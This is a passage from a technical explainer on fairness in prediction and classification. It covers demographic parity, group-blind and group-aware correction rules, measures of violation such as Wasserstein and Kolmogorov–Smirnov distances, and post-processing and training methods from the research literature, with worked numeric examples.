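Divol and Gaucher prove that a most accurate fair rule exists, is unique, and needs no randomisation, provided that Y has a finite second moment and that η is not an exact function of Δ for any positive share of people outside the neutral features. The test-score example violates the second condition. The optimal prediction depends on a person's features only through η(x) and Δ(x). It has no explicit formula like the one for group-aware rules, because the matching involves two numbers per person and a ranking orders people by only one. If the features contain the group, |Δ| is constant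 within each group and the theorem reduces to the group-aware result. According to Generali Lince and colleagues, the extension to more than two groups was still open in May 2026.

### Why order cannot survive

The swap of types B and D illustrates a general result. Divol and Gaucher prove that no fair group-blind rule strictly preserves order if every feature combination can occur in either group and the best unconstrained prediction violates parity. Strict order preservation means that, within a group, a person with a higher η always receives a higher final prediction.

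Suppose a fair rule f preserved strict order. Two members of a group with the same prediction would have the same η, since otherwise f would rank one above the other. So η would be a function of f. This function would be the same in both groups, because each feature combination occurs in both and f ignores the group. Any function of a score that satisfies parity also satisfies parity, so η would satisfy it too, which contradicts the assumption.

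The strictness matters because a constant score satisfies parity and preserves order in the weaker sense used for group-aware rules, since it never puts a weaker person above a stronger one. The same is true of a two-valued score that splits people at a threshold of η where the groups happen to have equal acceptance rates.

### From scores to decisions

For group-aware rules, a lender can compute the optimal fair score once and then choose any threshold. Whether this works for group-blind rules depends on a condition that Divol and Gaucher call nestedness.

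Consider a lender that breaks even on applicants who repay with probability y. A higher y means a stricter lender. Extending a result of Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, Divol and Gaucher show that the best fair group-blind decision is to approve an applicant when

η(x) ≥ y + κΔ(x),

where the lender chooses κ to make the groups' approval rates equal. If κ is positive, applicants whose features point to group 1 face a higher bar, whatever group they are in.

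The problem is nested if anyone the lender refuses at one value of y is also refused at every higher value. In that case, thresholds on the optimal fair score give the optimal decisions at every y. The score can also be built from the decisions, because a person's score is the highest y at which the lender would still approve them. If the problem is not nested, at least one threshold on the optimal fair score gives a suboptimal decision rule. The group-aware problem is always nested under the paper's assumptions.

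A finite example shows how nestedness can fail. The groups are equally large.

| Type | Share of group 1 | Share of group 2 | Share of all | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 25% | 5% | 15% | 90% |
| F | 50% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| G | 15% | 35% | 25% | 80% |
| H | 10% | 30% | 20% | 10% |

Types E and F are each 20 percentage points more common in group 1 than in group 2, and types G and H are each 20 points more common in group 2. To satisfy parity, a lender that approves both E and F would have to approve both G and H, but H is too risky. So the lender approves G and either E or F.

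When y is 0.5, type F is worth more than type E, because 40 × 0.2 = 8 is greater than 15 × 0.4 = 6. The lender approves F and G, which make up 65 per cent of each group, and refuses E, the most reliable borrowers. When y is 0.65, type E is worth more, because 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 is greater than 40 × 0.05 = 2. This stricter lender approves E and G, which make up 40 per cent of each group. No single score with a movable threshold could produce both decisions, because raising the threshold cannot admit type E applicants who were refused at the lower one.

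In the formula, κ can be 0.35 at the lower y and 0.15 at the higher y. The bar for type E then falls from 97 to 85 per cent as the lender becomes stricter.

### Do trained models guess the group?

These theorems describe ideal rules built with full knowledge of the population. Experiments have tested whether methods used in practice behave the same way. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that use the protected attribute in training but produce a group-blind classifier.

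In one simulation of 2,000 job applicants, past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged about 11 years for men and about 5 for women. Women also tended to have longer hair. A published fairness method, trained on these data with experience and hair length as inputs, nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the old process would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

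Their second test used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost the same admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. Even so, the fairness method mostly promoted applicants whose features looked female and demoted those whose features looked male. Of the 43 applicants it switched to rejection, 5 were women. The theory predicts that a blind correction will harm women like these, though this is a small number from one dataset with an artificial bias.

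They also used five public datasets to compare the blind method with a rule that sets a separate threshold for each group. They chose the thresholds to match the blind method's accuracy. The table gives the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's.

| Dataset | No correction | Blind method | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
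| Marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee attrition | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer attrition | 49% | 84% | 100% |

Part of the gap comes from the blind method only approximating the parity constraint, not from being unable to see the group. On the income and credit data, the method moved slightly away from parity. Lipton and his co-authors also prove that a group-blind classifier is never more accurate than the best group-aware one with the same acceptance rates, because the group-aware rule can take the most promising people from each group.

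In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict attributes such as "smiling" or "attractive" from photographs of celebrities, with increasingly strong penalties for violating parity. They then tested how well a linear model could recover the protected attribute from the network's last internal layer. In 71 of 72 combinations of target and protected attribute, recovery improved as the penalty grew, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. For one pair, the accuracy of recovering gender rose by more than 8 percentage points to 98 per cent.

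A network could contain this information without using it, so Lohaus and colleagues also tested whether it was used. They trained a network with two outputs, one for the task and one for gender, and found a weighted sum of the two that matched the fair network's decisions about as closely as a retrained copy of that network did. They then replaced each person's gender output with a typical value for the other gender. For the fairest models, up to 30 per cent of decisions changed, compared with about 7 per cent when they retrained a model from a different random start.

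This is good evidence that the fair networks had, in effect, learned different cut-offs for men and women. But the 30 per cent comes from the reconstructed model, and gender is far easier to tell from a photograph than from most application forms. The changes were small when the penalty had only slightly narrowed the gap. Lohaus and colleagues did not expect the finding to hold for methods that remove group information from the internal representation.

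Newer methods explicitly use η and Δ, which earlier methods used only implicitly. Generali Lince and colleagues estimate both for each person and compute predictions from them. In 2026 they tested this by predicting first-year grades for 20,649 law students and violent crime in 1,994 US communities. Their blind rule stayed close to group-aware rules in its balance of accuracy and parity. It generally did better than guessing each group and applying the group-aware correction to the guess, because a guess discards the strength of the evidence about the group.

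Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, reach a similar conclusion for equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people with a positive outcome. In the best blind classifier, the sign of the correction is a best guess of the person's group, and its size reflects how certain that guess is. They attribute the extra loss of accuracy from not seeing the group to errors in predicting it. If the fairness requirement is very strict, those errors can leave the classifier with no useful accuracy.

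### When blindness is worth its price

The legal case for a blind rule is that US law forbids adjusting employment test scores by race or sex, and a blind rule does not do this. Lohaus and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because disparate treatment can rest on an inferred attribute. In their view, using a model with explicit group cut-offs is clearly disparate treatment, and so is using a fair network that systematically makes the same decisions. A court might instead rely on the distinction in *Ricci* between designing a test and discarding its results. Lohaus and colleagues want the law changed to allow such methods explicitly.

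Another reason to use a blind rule is privacy, since applicants may not want to state their race or religion and a blind rule does not require it. But the designer still needs group labels for the people in the training data, and the finished model may reveal private information. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) found that fairness corrections made image classifiers more vulnerable to attacks that infer a person's sensitive attributes or whether their data were used in training. The proposed attack compares the corrected model's predictions with those of an uncorrected one, so an organisation that releases only one of the models would be less exposed to it.

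When the attribute is missing at prediction time, a group-aware rule cannot be used, which leaves a blind correction or none. For example, a lender might have group labels for a research sample but not for new customers. Generali Lince and colleagues show that a lender with a noisy indicator of the group can add it to the features. The optimal rule then moves from the blind towards the group-aware solution as the indicator becomes more reliable.

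Despite these reasons, a blind rule can harm people who resemble the other group. A member of a disadvantaged group whose features look like the majority's receives the correction meant for the majority. Chzhen and Schreuder consider this harm serious enough to call their own rules unsuitable for real use, despite the formal guarantees, and propose letting the rule use the group. Lipton and his co-authors add that group thresholds can be set so that no one in the disadvantaged group loses a positive decision. A blind rule can't generally guarantee this because it doesn't use group membership.

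Blind corrections also give designers a bad incentive to add features that reveal the group, even ones unrelated to the outcome, because doing so can improve the trade-off between accuracy and parity. Hair length helped in the simulation because it revealed the group. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) warns that such methods ignore the causes of a disparity and, once in use, risk amplifying the injustice they are meant to correct.

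How serious these objections are depends on why someone wants the rule to be blind. If the aim is to keep group membership from influencing how an applicant is judged, the optimal blind rule fails, because it changes predictions according to how strongly the features indicate a group. If the reason is a legal ban on entering the attribute, or a lack of data, the rule may still be the best one available. The designer should then use the labelled development data to count how many members of the disadvantaged group the correction would harm. In the four-type example, it would harm the 30 per cent of group 2 who are of type A or B, the only members of that group with a best prediction of 60 or more.

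## Approximate parity and learning from data

Exact parity can make predictions much less accurate, and a rule learned from a sample will miss it slightly anyway. A designer therefore has to decide how to measure a violation, how large a violation to accept, and how to stay within that limit for people outside the sample.

### Measuring a violation

For a decision with one known threshold t, the natural measure is the gap in acceptance rates, |F₁(t) − F₂(t)|. That gap doesn't measure disparity at other thresholds, but the largest gap over all thresholds does. Statisticians call this the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. It is 25 percentage points for the earlier groups with scores uniform on 0 to 100 and on 25 to 75.

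The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance does not measure how far apart the groups' scores are. Suppose insurance premiums have the same distribution in both groups, except that a random 5 per cent of group 2 pay 1,000 more. The distance is then at most 5 percentage points, although group 2 pays 50 more on average. Wasserstein distances take the size of the gap into account. One of them, W₁, is the average absolute gap between the two groups' scores at the same rank, which is 50 here.

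But a small Wasserstein distance can hide a large gap in decisions. If everyone in group 1 scores 50 and everyone in group 2 scores 51, W₁ is only 1, yet a lender that accepts scores above 50 accepts all of group 2 and none of group 1. This can happen only when many people have nearly the same score. If the density of scores is at most C in both groups, the largest gap in acceptance rates, k, satisfies

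k ≤ √(C × W₁).

This holds because W₁ equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. If the gap is k at one threshold, it shrinks by at most C per point on either side, so the area is at least k²/C. For example, if the density is at most 0.02 per point and W₁ is 1, the gap is at most about 14 percentage points at any threshold. Chzhen and Schreuder prove a similar bound for their own Wasserstein measure.

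Total variation, a fourth measure, is the largest difference between the groups in the probability of any set of predictions. It can be large even when the differences are trivial. If group 1's scores are spread evenly over the even numbers from 0 to 98 and group 2's over the odd numbers from 1 to 99, total variation has its maximum value of 1, while the largest gap in acceptance rates at any cutoff is 2 percentage points.

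Chzhen and Schreuder prefer Wasserstein distances partly because multiplying every score by ten increases the measured violation, whereas the Kolmogorov–Smirnov and total variation distances stay the same. This sensitivity to scale is an advantage if the score is a salary or a premium, but if the score only ranks applicants, its units are arbitrary, and a measure that depends on them is harder to interpret.

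### The price of a partial correction

Chzhen and Schreuder define the unfairness U(f) of a rule as the weighted sum of squared W₂ distances from the groups' prediction distributions to their barycentre. For the best unconstrained prediction η, this number equals the cost of full parity for group-aware rules, so unfairness and error have the same units. Suppose a designer is willing to leave a fraction α of the unfairness, so that U(f) ≤ αU(η). The smallest possible extra error is then

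(1 − √α)² U(η).

The lower bound comes from the triangle inequality. Moving the groups' unconstrained distributions to any common distribution requires a distance of at least √U(η). One way to get there is to go first to the distributions that f produces and from those to their barycentre. The first leg is no longer than the square root of f's extra error, and the second is √U(f), so

√U(η) ≤ √(extra error of f) + √U(f) ≤ √(extra error of f) + √α √U(η).

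Rearranging and squaring gives the bound. A simple mixture of the unconstrained prediction and the optimal fair rule f\* reaches it:

f_α(x, s) = √α η(x, s) + (1 − √α) f\*(x, s).

This rule moves every prediction a fraction 1 − √α of the way to its value under full parity, so its squared error is (1 − √α)² times the squared error under full parity. Since f\* preserves order within groups, the gap between the groups at each rank shrinks to √α of its original size, and the unfairness, which is computed from squared gaps, shrinks to α of its original value.

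The theorem assumes that no single score has positive probability, but the calculation also works for the four types of applicant if the employer breaks ties at random. Full parity then results in a loss of 155.

| Unfairness left (α) | Gap left at each rank | Extra mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 1/2 | 71% | 13.3 |
| 1/4 | 50% | 38.75 |
| 1/100 | 10% | 125.6 |
| 0 | 0% | 155 |

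Chzhen and Schreuder emphasise that halving the unfairness adds only about 8.5 per cent as much error as removing it. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because unfairness is measured as a squared distance, and halving it narrows the gaps between groups by only 29 per cent. Halving the gaps adds a quarter of the error that removing them would add. Closing the last tenth of the gap adds more error than closing any other tenth, almost a fifth of the total.

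Other measures may improve more slowly. At α = 1/4, the groups' average predictions move from 65 and 45 to 60 and 50, while the largest gap in acceptance rates falls only from 40 to 30 points. The same correction therefore removes 75 per cent of the violation by one measure, 50 per cent by another and 25 per cent by a third.

### Where the remaining gap goes

Wang and colleagues set an absolute limit on the Wasserstein distance between any two groups, and the choice of distance determines who still faces a gap. With two groups and squared error, the best rule keeps the weighted average of the groups' scores at each rank, so the limit changes only the gap between them. A limit on W₂ multiplies every gap by the same factor, as in the formula above. A limit on W₁ subtracts the same amount from every gap and closes any gap smaller than that amount. A limit on W∞, the largest gap at any rank,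 reduces gaps above the limit to the limit and leaves the others unchanged.

The table applies these rules to the four types, with each limit set at half the original distance. It omits the bottom and top tenths because they have no gap to begin with.

| Ranks | Original gap | W₁ at most 10 | W₂ at most 12.45 | W∞ at most 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–30% | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 30–40% | 30 | 16.7 | 15 | 25 |
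| 40–60% | 20 | 6.7 | 10 | 20 |
| 60–70% | 50 | 36.7 | 25 | 25 |
| 70–90% | 30 | 16.7 | 15 | 25 |
| Extra error | 0 | 31.7 | 38.75 | 17.5 |

The limit on W₁ makes the groups match exactly at some ranks but leaves a gap of 36.7 points at others. The limit on W∞ is better for an employer who mainly cares about the largest gap between the groups at any rank.

A designer can also add λ times the violation to the error and minimise the sum, where a larger λ means a stricter penalty. Generali Lince and colleagues compare two such penalties. With squared W₂, everyone's prediction moves part of the way towards parity. With total variation, moving two people's predictions closer together doesn't reduce the penalty unless they become equal, so the best rule merges a pair completely when that adds little error and otherwise leaves both predictions alone. They associate the first penalty with egalitarianism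 and the second with sufficientarianism, the view that what matters is that people have enough. The link to sufficientarianism is loose, because total variation merges the pairs that add the least error when merged, whether or not anyone in them is badly off. In their experiments the W₂ penalty usually gave the better trade-off, even when they measured the violation by total variation.

Their results also cover group-blind rules. Such a rule matches people whose features point to different groups, and under the W₂ penalty the gap between the best predictions of a matched pair shrinks by the factor

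1 / (1 + λ(|Δ(x)| + |Δ(x′)|)),

where Δ measures how strongly the features indicate the group. Pairs with more revealing features therefore move closer together. With λ = 1, the four types A, B, C and D receive 68.8, 55.6, 44.4 and 51.2. The extra error is 234 instead of 500, and the difference between the groups' averages falls from 20 to 6.4. Type B ranks above type D again, which exact parity had prevented, but type D still ranks above type C.

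### Parity at some scores only

Many organisations care about particular parts of the distribution. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* points out that employers report medians and quartiles under British and European pay-transparency rules, and that US lending audits compare approval rates at the thresholds lenders use. For each chosen threshold z, the designer can either fix in advance the share of each group's predictions that must fall at or below z, or only require that share to be equal across groups.

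The best rule attaches a penalty or a reward to predictions below each threshold. It keeps a person's unconstrained prediction unless moving it across a threshold would reduce the penalty or increase the reward by more than the squared error it adds. Only predictions near a threshold change, and they move just far enough to cross it.

With the same uniform scores and equally large groups, a threshold of 70 accepts 30 per cent of group 1 and 10 per cent of group 2. Equalising these rates with the least extra error means lowering group 1 scores between 70 and 76.7 to exactly 70, and raising group 2 scores between 63.3 and 70 to just above 70. Both rates become 23.3 per cent, and the extra error is 1.5, compared with 52 for full parity.

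The correction loses little accuracy because it ensures parity only at the chosen threshold. If the organisation later raises the threshold to 71, it accepts 23.3 per cent of group 1 but only 8 per cent of group 2. The correction also gives the same prediction to two members of group 2 whose best predictions are 64 and 70. The paper warns that a poor choice of thresholds can hide disparities elsewhere or serve as superficial compliance.

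Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require the whole distribution of predictions to match across groups above a cut-off c. Their examples are a hospital that monitors high-risk patients and an authority that gives housing aid to the applicants with the highest priority. The designer fixes the share p of each group that falls at or below c, or lets an algorithm find the share that gives the most accurate predictions. Below rank p, people keep their own predictions, capped at c. Above it, everyone receives the average across groups of the predictions at their rank, raised to c if it is lower. If any average has to be raised, no rule is exactly optimal, because a prediction of exactly c counts as below the cut-off. The designer has to set those predictions slightly above c, and can make the resulting loss in accuracy as small as desired.

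The next table compares these requirements on the uniform scores. Each cell in the last three columns gives the acceptance rates of group 1 and group 2.

| Requirement | Extra error | Above 20 | Above 70 | Above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80%, 100% | 30%, 10% | 20%, 0% |
| Equal rates at 70 | 1.5 | 80%, 100% | 23%, 23% | 20%, 0% |
| Half the gap at every rank | 13 | 84%, 98% | 27%, 18% | 16%, 2% |
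| Equal distributions above 50 | 26 | 80%, 100% | 23%, 23% | 10%, 10% |
| Full parity | 52 | 90%, 90% | 23%, 23% | 10%, 10% |

For a hospital that acts only on high scores, parity in the upper half of the scores is as useful as full parity and sacrifices half as much accuracy. Halving the gap between groups everywhere sacrifices even less accuracy, but it does not equalise the rates at any threshold that matters to the hospital.

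### Substitutes that are easier to optimise

Chzhen and Schreuder list several simpler conditions that researchers have used instead of parity, including zero correlation between score and group. With two groups, zero correlation means that both groups have the same average score. This condition is easy to impose, but a few extreme scores can be enough to satisfy it.

Suppose 99 per cent of group 1 score 1 and the rest score −99, while 99 per cent of group 2 score −1 and the rest score 99. Both averages are zero, so the covariance between group and score is zero. A rule that accepts positive scores still accepts 99 per cent of group 1 and 1 per cent of group 2.

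Even if a designer applies the covariance limit to the decisions themselves, a fixed limit allows a larger gap in acceptance rates when one group is small. The covariance between group membership and the decision equals p(1 − p) times the gap, where p is one group's share of the population. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of 4 percentage points when the groups are equally large, but 34 points when one group makes up 3 per cent of the population.

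A designer can still use a substitute to find candidate rules, as long as the final check uses the acceptance rates or distributions that people will experience.

### Correcting a trained predictor

The most direct way to learn a group-aware rule is to train an ordinary predictor first and correct its output afterwards. Wang and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Train a predictor on people whose outcomes are known.
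2. Apply it to a separate sample and sort the predictions within each group, which gives an estimate of each group's quantile function.
3. Adjust these quantile functions to meet the chosen tolerance.
4. For a new person, find the rank of their prediction within their group and return the adjusted score at that rank.

With squared error, the second sample needs only features and groups, because parity does not involve the outcome.

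The guarantee for parity is stronger than the one for accuracy. Le Nhat and colleagues prove that the expected gap above their cut-off is at most a constant divided by √(pN), where N is the size of the second sample and p is the smallest group's share of the population. This holds for any population and any initial predictor because the correction works with ranks. Halving the bound takes four times as many people, and the smaller the smallest group's share, the larger the sample needed for the same bound.

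Accuracy depends on the initial predictor. Wang and colleagues show that the squared distance between the estimated and ideal quantile functions is of order ρ² + 1/n, where ρ is the initial predictor's typical error and n is the size of the second sample. They assume that the two samples are independent, predictions are bounded, and the density of the true scores in each group is neither zero nor infinite anywhere in its range.

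Collecting more data cannot remove the error that parity adds. Chzhen and Schreuder prove that any method that reliably leaves at most a fraction α of the unfairness U(η) has an error of at least the larger of two quantities, up to constants. The first is the error of ordinary estimation without a constraint, and the second is (1 − √α)²U(η). In a linear model with d features, K groups that differ only by a constant, and noise of variance σ², the first is about σ²(d + K)/n, so only the first shrinks as n grows. They also give a method that matches the bound in this model.

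Correcting a predictor after training does not necessarily waste data compared with building parity in from the start. Fukuchi's 2025 paper on meta-optimality proves that, under its conditions on the data, correcting an optimal conventional regression method gives the best possible rate of error under exact parity.

Wang and colleagues tested their method on records of 207,019 working adults in California from the 2018 American Community Survey. They predicted the logarithm of income, using race only to define the groups. The uncorrected predictor explained 58.2 per cent of the variation in log income, and W₂ between the predictions for white and non-white adults was 0.19. Full correction on the second sample removed more than 90 per cent of this gap in the test data and reduced the share of variation explained by 0.8 percentage points.

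With about half the gap left, the method recovered 61 per cent of the lost accuracy, while Chzhen and Schreuder's formula predicts about 73 per cent. Part of the difference is an artefact. When the tolerance is loose enough to require no correction, the program returns the original predictions without passing them through estimated ranks, a step that accounts for about a tenth of the total loss. Excluding that loss, the recovery is about 69 per cent. In Chzhen and Schreuder's simulations, averaged over 50 samples, removing almost half the gap lost about a quarter as much accuracy as removing all of it, as the formula predicts.

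A second analysis compared white, Black and Asian adults. The largest gap fell from 0.279 to 0.082, a smaller reduction than with two groups, and the explained variation fell by 1 percentage point. The largest gap was between Black and Asian adults at every tolerance, so an analyst who compared each minority only with the white majority would have missed it. Both analyses used a single split of the data, and the model treated codes for categories such as occupation as ordinary numbers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

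### Correcting a rule that cannot see the group

Ranks within groups are useless when the group is unknown at prediction time. Chzhen and colleagues developed a correction for this case in 2024. From labelled data, it estimates the best prediction η(x) and the probability of each group given the features. It then restricts predictions to a grid of values y and attaches a price to each combination of value and group. A person receives the prediction y with a probability proportional to

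exp(β × (price of y for this person − (η(x) − y)²)).

The adjustment for a person with features x is a weighted sum over groups, with weights 1 − P(S = s | x)/P(S = s), so someone whose features are typical of a group in which y is already too common becomes less likely to receive y. The number β controls the randomness. With a large β, nearly everyone receives the value with the best balance of adjustment and accuracy, while a small β spreads the probabilities more widely and makes the adjustments easier to compute.

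The algorithm starts with all Lagrange multipliers at zero, which gives an accurate but unfair rule, and adjusts them using one unlabelled person at a time. It aims to minimise a convex objective. Apart from the allowed tolerance, the objective's slope with respect to a multiplier equals the difference between how often the rule predicts y overall and in that group. An objective value close to the minimum does not guarantee a small slope, so the algorithm uses an optimisation method that controls the slope directly.

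If η and the group probabilities are known and η is bounded, both the excess violation and the excess error fall in proportion to 1/√T, ignoring logarithms, where T is the number of unlabelled people. The excess error is measured against the best deterministic rule that meets half the tolerance. If the two functions are estimated, the estimation errors add to these bounds. Poor estimates of the group probabilities directly increase the violation of parity, so this guarantee is weaker than the one for group-aware rules.

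Generali Lince and colleagues compared this method with their own on the law school and crime data, over ten random splits. Their method solves the matching problem directly, without a grid or a randomised rule. It balanced accuracy and parity at least as well as the earlier method and ran up to 28 times faster. However, it handles only two groups, and unlike the 2024 method, it does not yet have a formal guarantee for finite samples.

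### Turning parity into weighted classification

A designer who controls the training can include parity from the beginning. The reductions approach of Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, from 2018, does this with any algorithm that can train a classifier on weighted examples. Suppose success is Y = 1, failure is Y = 0, and the acceptance rates are q₁ and q₂. To discourage a gap in favour of group 1, the designer minimises

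error rate + κ(q₁ − q₂).

Both terms are averages over people, so each person has a separate penalty for being accepted instead of rejected. With equally large groups, the penalty is 1 − 2Y + 2κ in group 1 and 1 − 2Y − 2κ in group 2. The designer labels a person "accept" if the penalty is negative and "reject" otherwise, and weights the person by its absolute value. At κ = 0.4, a successful member of group 1 has a weight of 0.2 and a successful member of group 2 has a weight of 1.8. The classifier can still be group-blind, because only the weights depend on the group.

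The algorithm then repeatedly trains a classifier on the current weights, measures the gap, and raises or lowers κ accordingly. Its output is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds.

In the four-type example, let the best prediction be the percentage chance of success. With κ = 0, the classifier accepts types A and B, which make up 70 per cent of group 1 and 30 per cent of group 2. With κ = 0.4, it accepts A, B and D, which make up 80 per cent of group 1 and 70 per cent of group 2. With κ = 0.6, it accepts A, C and D, which make up 70 per cent of group 1 and 80 per cent of group 2. Choosing between the last two classifiers by a coin toss accepts 75 per cent of each group. This raises the error rate from 30 per cent at κ = 0 to 45 per cent, the lowest possible in this example for a group-blind rule that satisfies parity.

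The guarantee comes from treating the procedure as a game, in which one side chooses a mixture of classifiers Q and the other chooses κ between −B and B. Let ε be the permitted gap, and let

L(Q, κ) = error rate of Q + κ(q₁ − q₂) − |κ|ε.

Suppose the procedure stops at a pair (Q̂, κ̂) that neither side could improve by more than ν, and let Q\* be the most accurate mixture with a permitted gap. Then

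error of Q̂ = L(Q̂, 0) ≤ L(Q̂, κ̂) + ν ≤ L(Q\*, κ̂) + 2ν ≤ error of Q\* + 2ν.

The same argument, with 0 replaced by whichever of B and −B penalises the gap, bounds the gap by ε + (1 + 2ν)/B. These bounds apply to the training data, so a designer has to allow for sampling error. They also assume that the classifier finds the best rule in its class in every round, which is hard for many classes.

The 2019 version for scores, by Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, imposes constraints at every point of its grid. Chzhen and colleagues regard it as the standard way to build parity into the training of a regression model. They add that, based on its own theory, the method appears not to be computationally efficient, because it relies on perfect solutions to some of the intermediate optimisation problems.

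### Penalties during training

Penalties are the easiest method to add to a neural network. The designer minimises the average loss plus λ times a measure of violation, usually by gradient descent. Acceptance rates do not change when a score moves slightly without crossing the threshold, so they provide no useful gradient. The designer has to replace them with something smooth, such as average predicted probabilities. As with other substitutes, these averages can be equal across groups while the acceptance rates differ.

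For a fixed λ, a rule that minimises the sum has the lowest loss among all available rules with no larger violation, because any such rule with a lower loss would also have a lower sum. But gradient descent on a neural network may not find the minimum. A designer also cannot tell from this argument how large a violation a given λ will leave, so they have to train with several values and compare the results on separate data.

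Generali Lince and colleagues tested one such method, FRAPPÉ (2024), which keeps the original predictor and trains a neural network with a penalised loss to add a correction. On the law school and crime data, FRAPPÉ's error grew as they increased the penalty, and it still failed to reach parity. They were comparing it with their own method, but the results illustrate that a larger penalty does not guarantee a smaller gap.

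Like exact parity with weights equal to the population shares, a penalty can favour the majority in the sense of leaving its predictions nearly unchanged. Suppose the groups' average predictions differ, and the designer penalises the squared difference. Let the correction shift each group by a constant, a₁ for group 1 and a₂ for group 2, towards the other. The added error is p₁a₁² + p₂a₂², and the penalty depends only on a₁ + a₂, so the cheapest combination satisfies

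p₁a₁ = p₂a₂.

If group 1 makes up 90 per cent of the population, group 2 moves nine times as far as group 1 for any value of λ. Wang and colleagues observed the same effect with a limit instead of a penalty. In a simulation with three groups, the smallest group (about 20 per cent of the sample) moved by 1.58 on average, and the largest (about 51 per cent) moved by 0.54.

This harms the minority if its predicted salaries are high, because it would bear most of the reduction. If they are low, the minority would instead receive most of the increase.
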